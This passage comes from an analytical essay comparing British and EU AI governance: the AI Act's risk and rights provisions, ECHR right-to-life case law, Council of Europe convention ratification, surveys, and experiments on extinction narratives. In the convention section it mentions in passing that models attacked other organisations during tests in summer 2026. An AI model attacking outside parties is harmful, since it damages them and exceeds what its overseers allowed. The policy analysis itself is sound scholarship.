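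The history is the weakest part of the argument. The link between Westphalia and chatbots is remote, and Britain took part in the same balancing. One of Mei and Sag's own examples is Britain's rivalry with Russia in Central Asia. If that past made the EU cautious about risk, it should have made Britain cautious too. The argument also does not separate legislators' reasons for granting a right from what people can do with it. The EU's data protection regulation lets people correct the records that organisations hold about them. Somebody who uses it to remove a debt she never owed gets the correction even if the legislators only wanted a stable market.

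Their comparison is with the United States, so it is not direct evidence about Britain. But their narrower claim, that rights and risk work together in EU law, matters a great deal here, and it can be checked against the AI Act.

### Articles 9 and 27 of the AI Act

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, much as an engineer or an insurer would. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must:

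- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- estimate them, both for the intended use and for misuse that it can reasonably foresee
- evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after release
- adopt measures against them, so that it can judge the remaining risk acceptable

One foreseeable risk of software that ranks job applicants, for example, is that it will rank women lower than equally good men. Before testing, the provider would choose a measure of this gap and a limit on it. The provider would then run the software on sample applications and retrain it if the gap exceeded the limit. Some gap might remain, and the provider would have to judge whether it was acceptable.

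This strongly supports Mei and Sag. Under Article 9, the provider treats discrimination much as a carmaker treats a faulty brake, and the article gives the rejected applicant no claim. Even these duties depend on an earlier judgement about risk, since they apply only to high-risk systems. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an appliedAI Institute study of more than 100 AI systems that classed 18% as high-risk, 42% as low-risk and the other 40% as unclear.

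Article 27 covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect and what specific harm those people might suffer. They must also explain who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national regulator of the results.

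The law calls this a fundamental rights impact assessment, but it is also a risk assessment. It deals with likely harm to categories of people, and a bad result doesn't automatically forbid the organisation from going ahead.

Other parts of the Act fit Mei and Sag's argument less well. Article 85 lets anyone who believes there has been a breach of the Act complain to the national regulator. Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision demand a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it. These are individual rights in the ordinary sense. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither these rights nor the assessment in Article 27. Legislators added all three to a law that was originally even more concerned with risk management. Mei and Sag are largely right about how the Act works, but they go too far in writing that EU AI regulation has "very little to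 do with fundamental rights".

One could also reverse their argument. *Fortifying Digital Europe*, Lingevičius's 2025 doctoral dissertation at Vilnius University, analyses EU policy on AI as a process of "riskification", in which officials come to treat an issue as a set of risks to manage. In this account, the policy protects fundamental rights alongside democracy and safety, so managing risk is a way to protect rights. It is hard to choose between the two readings by looking at Article 9, because a provider that reduces discrimination does the same work in either case. Both readings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a government must choose between risk and rights.

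### The right to life

Rights law also covers catastrophe, at least in principle. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, protects the right to life. It forbids governments to kill people, and it also requires them to take reasonable steps against serious dangers that they know about or ought to know about.

The clearest example is *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), a case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. The explosion, in April 1993, buried the houses below and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act, and that states need laws and safeguards suited to dangerous activities.

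A lawyer could apply the same reasoning to a frontier model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. If a government's own testing institute had warned it of the danger and it did nothing, its legal position would be weak. No court seems to have ruled on such a case yet, but a human rights committee that asks for limits on very powerful AI, as Sobel's did, is still dealing with human rights.

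Rights law works less well when a danger threatens everybody. In 2024 the same court ruled that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, in a case brought by a group of older women. The court let their association make the claim but turned away the individual women, because none had shown that she was affected severely enough to count as a victim. Someone worried about loss of control over AI would probably face the same difficulty. Courts also tend to examine a danger only after it has hurt someone, which would be too late if the danger were human extinction.

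### The Council of Europe's convention

Britain and the EU both signed a treaty that deals with risk and rights together. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024, and both signed that day. The text, which the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce, has three main parts:

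- *Principles.* Governments must adopt measures to protect dignity, equality and privacy, and to ensure transparency and accountability. They must also promote reliable systems, as appropriate.
- *Remedies.* Where AI significantly affects human rights, the people concerned must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to a competent authority.
- *Risk management.* Governments must identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to take account of how severe and how probable the harm is, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

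The convention has large exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. Some of the British AISI's work could fall under that second exception, but a company's model isn't exempt merely because it is dangerous. Research and development is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That condition could matter after the summer of 2026, when models attacked other organisations during tests.

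Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the EU and Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. It lists no declaration by Britain.

In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, is less impressed by the combination of risk and rights. Stoyanova reviewed the negotiating documents and concludes that governments lowered the level of protection during the negotiations, partly through the risk-based approach. If measures can vary with the severity and probability of harm, a violation that seems unlikely or mild may get little attention. This is a better objection than the usual claim that risk and rights are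 opposites, because a law can include both and still weaken the rights through the language of risk.

The EU has ratified the convention, but Britain hasn't. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May, and the Dutch database lists no other ratifications. Ratifying required fairly little of the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that the EU will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. Legislators then delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so the EU has joined the treaty before some of the rules meant to implement it apply.

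When Britain signed the treaty, the Ministry of Justice said that it would enhance existing law once it took effect there. The Law Gazette reported the ministry's suggestion that parts of the Online Safety Act would deal better with biased data. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when the treaty would take effect in Britain (Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026)). In June a minister answered the same question without giving a date. She said that the convention was flexible and "does not create new human rights obligations" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), which seems to be an argument for ratifying it rather than waiting.

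British ratification would matter more than one might expect. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, and its 27 governments have decided that only the EU itself should become a party. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members, which include Britain, Norway and Switzerland. The Dutch database lists no ratification by any of them.

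The EU's ratification is some evidence for the claimed split, though two continental countries with strong reputations on human rights have been as slow as Britain to ratify.

### One per cent of a million people

Even if one treaty can cover both risk and rights, the two framings can lead to different decisions. If a government uses software to check a million people's benefit claims and wrongly stops payments to 1% of them, it has wronged 10,000 people.

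A risk regulator would compare the software with the alternative. If officials working by hand wrongly stop 2% of payments and the software wrongly stops half as many, the regulator could reasonably approve it. Rights law begins with each of the 10,000 people whose payments the software wrongly stops. Each should get an explanation, a way to challenge the decision and the money back. A woman who can't pay her rent because of the error should get these remedies even if the old system made more mistakes.

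A rights lawyer would also want to know who the 10,000 are. Suppose that 100,000 of the claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and that the software wrongs 5.5% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else:

(100,000 × 5.5%) + (900,000 × 0.5%) = 5,500 + 4,500 = 10,000

The overall error rate is still 1%, but members of the minority are eleven times as likely to lose their payments. A regulator who looked only at the total would miss this.

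Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model will help somebody kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is also 10,000. The risk regulator has an obvious reason to act before release. The rights lawyer doesn't yet have a client, and if the attack happens, most remedies will come too late for the victims.

So a difference remains between keeping the total harm down and owing something to each person. It matters most when money is short, because a government may have to choose between paying for tests of what models can do and paying for staff to hear appeals. But the difference is smaller in practice than in the example. A regulator can approve the benefits software on condition that people can appeal. Rights law also allows some harm, because most rights have limits. In the Cardiff case, the judges weighed the benefits of police cameras against Ed Bridges's privacy.

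This difference also doesn't divide Britain from continental Europe. British equality law gives individuals legal claims, while Article 9 of the EU's AI Act lets a company decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The compulsory list in the EU's Code of Practice is mostly about large-scale harm. The Commons business committee included both a duty to prevent harm and a set of digital rights among the five approaches in its report.

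EU law does give individuals somewhat more protection when a human official takes part in the decision. The British safeguards for automated decisions apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, whereas Article 86 can also cover a decision that an official made with the help of the software. In the benefits example, a British claimant might lose those safeguards if an official glanced at each result, depending on whether the glance counted as meaningful involvement.

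### Studies of policy texts

Counting the themes in policy documents might show how far governments' concerns differ. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) analysed eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025, including the AI Act, the ethics guidelines and the Code of Practice. They split each document into sentences and used software to sort the sentences into 227 groups by meaning. Two of the researchers, both specialists in EU policy on AI, gave each group up to three labels and ended with 100 distinct themes. A legal researcher also coded the AI Act and the ethics guidelines by hand as a check.

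They found that risk and data protection remained prominent throughout. Before the AI Act, the documents were mostly about ethics, data and risks to vulnerable groups, and afterwards they turned to enforcement, documentation and risk assessment. The environment and the future of work received less attention. Rights and risk were both among the main themes of the 2019 ethics guidelines, which is evidence against the view that the EU talked about one instead of the other.

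The move from ethics to enforcement may reflect the kind of document as much as a change of mind, because the four earlier documents were non-binding texts from the Commission's expert group, while the later four are a law and the guidance on it. About 14% of the groups also made too little sense to label, and the analysis included no British text.

Al-Maamari does include Britain, along with the EU, the United States and China. Al-Maamari draws on laws and policy documents, academic work, industry papers and interviews, and judges each system on criteria such as how well it reduces risk and how easily it adapts. Al-Maamari finds the EU's system structured and Britain's flexible, though Britain's could leave coverage uneven. This is again a difference over how to regulate. The examples come from medicine, finance, self-driving cars and facial recognition, so the study was unlikely to find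 much about extinction in either place. Al-Maamari also warns that the rules change quickly and that the choice of public sources may introduce bias.

According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), Bakiner studied 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different kinds of stakeholder framed their concerns about AI in distinct ways. The paper also describes work by Bareis and Katzenbach on national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they hoped for different things from it.

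Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos: one by people who fear extinction, one by an investor who wants AI to advance faster, and one by critics of its present harms. Their positions conflict sharply. But all three manifestos are American, and the researchers chose each as a clear example of its camp. Anyone comparing manifestos will tend to find opposition, since people write them to set themselves apart.

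None of these studies compares how much space British and continental governments give to catastrophe and to rights. Even a good count could be misleading for a text like the Bletchley Declaration, where the space given to a topic is a poor guide to its priority.

### Opinion surveys

The public might be divided in the way that governments are supposed to be. Several recent surveys put the same questions to people in Britain and on the continent:

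| Survey | Sample | European countries named |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 28,333 adults outside the US, January to April 2025 | Britain and nine EU countries, including France, Germany and Italy |
| Ipsos | About 21,000 adults online, September and October 2025 | Britain and seven EU countries, including France, Germany and Poland |
| Reuters Institute | Six countries, 2025 | Britain, France and Denmark |

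The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that about half of Italians and Greeks were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a larger share than in Britain. Respondents could also say they were equally concerned and excited. The interviews were by telephone in all ten European countries surveyed. Interviewers first described AI as a technology designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it.

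That result doesn't fit the idea that Britons are unusually frightened of AI, but it doesn't show what people feared. An Italian who expects to lose her job and a Briton who expects machines to take over would both choose "more concerned than excited". Pew Research Center also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU and 37% trusted the United States, so the EU's reputation as a regulator extends well beyond the EU itself. Pew didn't ask people in other countries whether they trusted Britain to regulate AI.

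Ipsos (2026) carried out its survey for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in what the public thinks of it. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers how people use generative AI, how they expect it to affect different areas of society, and how they feel about its use in journalism. This comes closer to distinguishing between kinds of harm, but people's expectation that AI will damage the news doesn't show how they would rank discrimination against loss of control.

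GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion research, warns that survey results depend heavily on the framing of the question, the sampling method and the timing. A useful test of the claimed split would be to ask people in Britain and continental Europe to rank the same list of harms, including both extinction and unfair decisions. Without such a test, there is little basis for saying that Britons and continental Europeans fear different things about AI.

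### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many critics of the Bletchley summit thought that attention to extinction would draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential threats, immediate threats such as bias, or benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant.

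Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people in every group still thought those harms more likely than extinction.

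One result came close to supporting the critics. It concerned how much immediate harms would matter if they happened, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Not measured on this scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans | Fall of 0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Rise of 0.11, not statistically significant |

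Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall in May just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it, so it was quite possibly chance. Unfortunately, only the May experiment had British participants, and the article gives a single figure for both countries. None of the three experiments had participants from continental Europe.

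The findings are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a frightening story makes people forget their other worries. But participants saw only a few headlines in an online survey, which is a poor substitute for months of news. Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work.

The experiments also can't show what happens inside a government, where the danger of distraction is probably greater. Ministers have to divide a limited budget and limited parliamentary time between issues, whereas a member of the public can worry about two things at once. British ministers dropped bias from AISI's remit, and they could have done so even if every voter cared about bias as much as before.

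### Who uses the contrast

Governments have used their chosen theme to promote themselves. In June 2023 Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. When negotiators agreed the AI Act that December, Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, celebrated the EU as the first continent to set clear rules for AI. Each was promoting his own side's speciality, and neither needed to claim that the other side was indifferent to it.

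Officials sometimes compare the two approaches directly. In *EU and UK approaches to AI*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, Niestadt (2025) interprets the renaming of AISI as a shift away from bias and discrimination and a move closer to the United States. Niestadt adds that both Britain and the EU had signed a convention that prohibits discrimination, and that the EU's latest focus was on innovation. The note is fairer than most summaries of the contrast. Politicians may cultivate the contrast to attract investment or influence, which is plausible but remains conjecture.

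Companies have taken positions that fit several theories about their motives. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Its head, Sam Altman, signed the statement on extinction in May 2023. Critics infer that AI companies prefer to discuss distant disasters because this takes attention away from duties they would have to meet now, but no documented plan connects OpenAI's lobbying to Altman's signature. Altman may have considered GPT-3 fairly harmless and its successors dangerous. LeCun accused the same companies of spreading fear to obtain rules, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that they want to avoid them.

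Campaigners have been more open about their reasons. In 2023 the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to concentrate on AI's real harms instead of "end-of-humanity hype". Some people on the safety side now give similar advice for tactical reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public action, and that people respond more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the team work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group whose own survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), found that people expected AI to make their lives worse in personal ways. The team say they want to mobilise people, and they treat the choice of harm as a way to reach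 an audience. This suggests that a campaigner's framing is a poor guide to what the campaigner fears most.

Editors and journalists have also set the two concerns against each other. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* ran an article on how elite American universities had become fixated on an AI apocalypse. *Nature* is based in London, so one of the best-known statements of the supposedly continental view came from a British publication. Journalists may like the contrast because conflict makes a better story than agreement, but that is a guess.

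Many people with nothing obvious to gain from the contrast repeat it. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that the AI Act "focuses on mitigating present harms rather than speculative future risks". They published this in 2025, after the Act's systemic-risk tier had become law.
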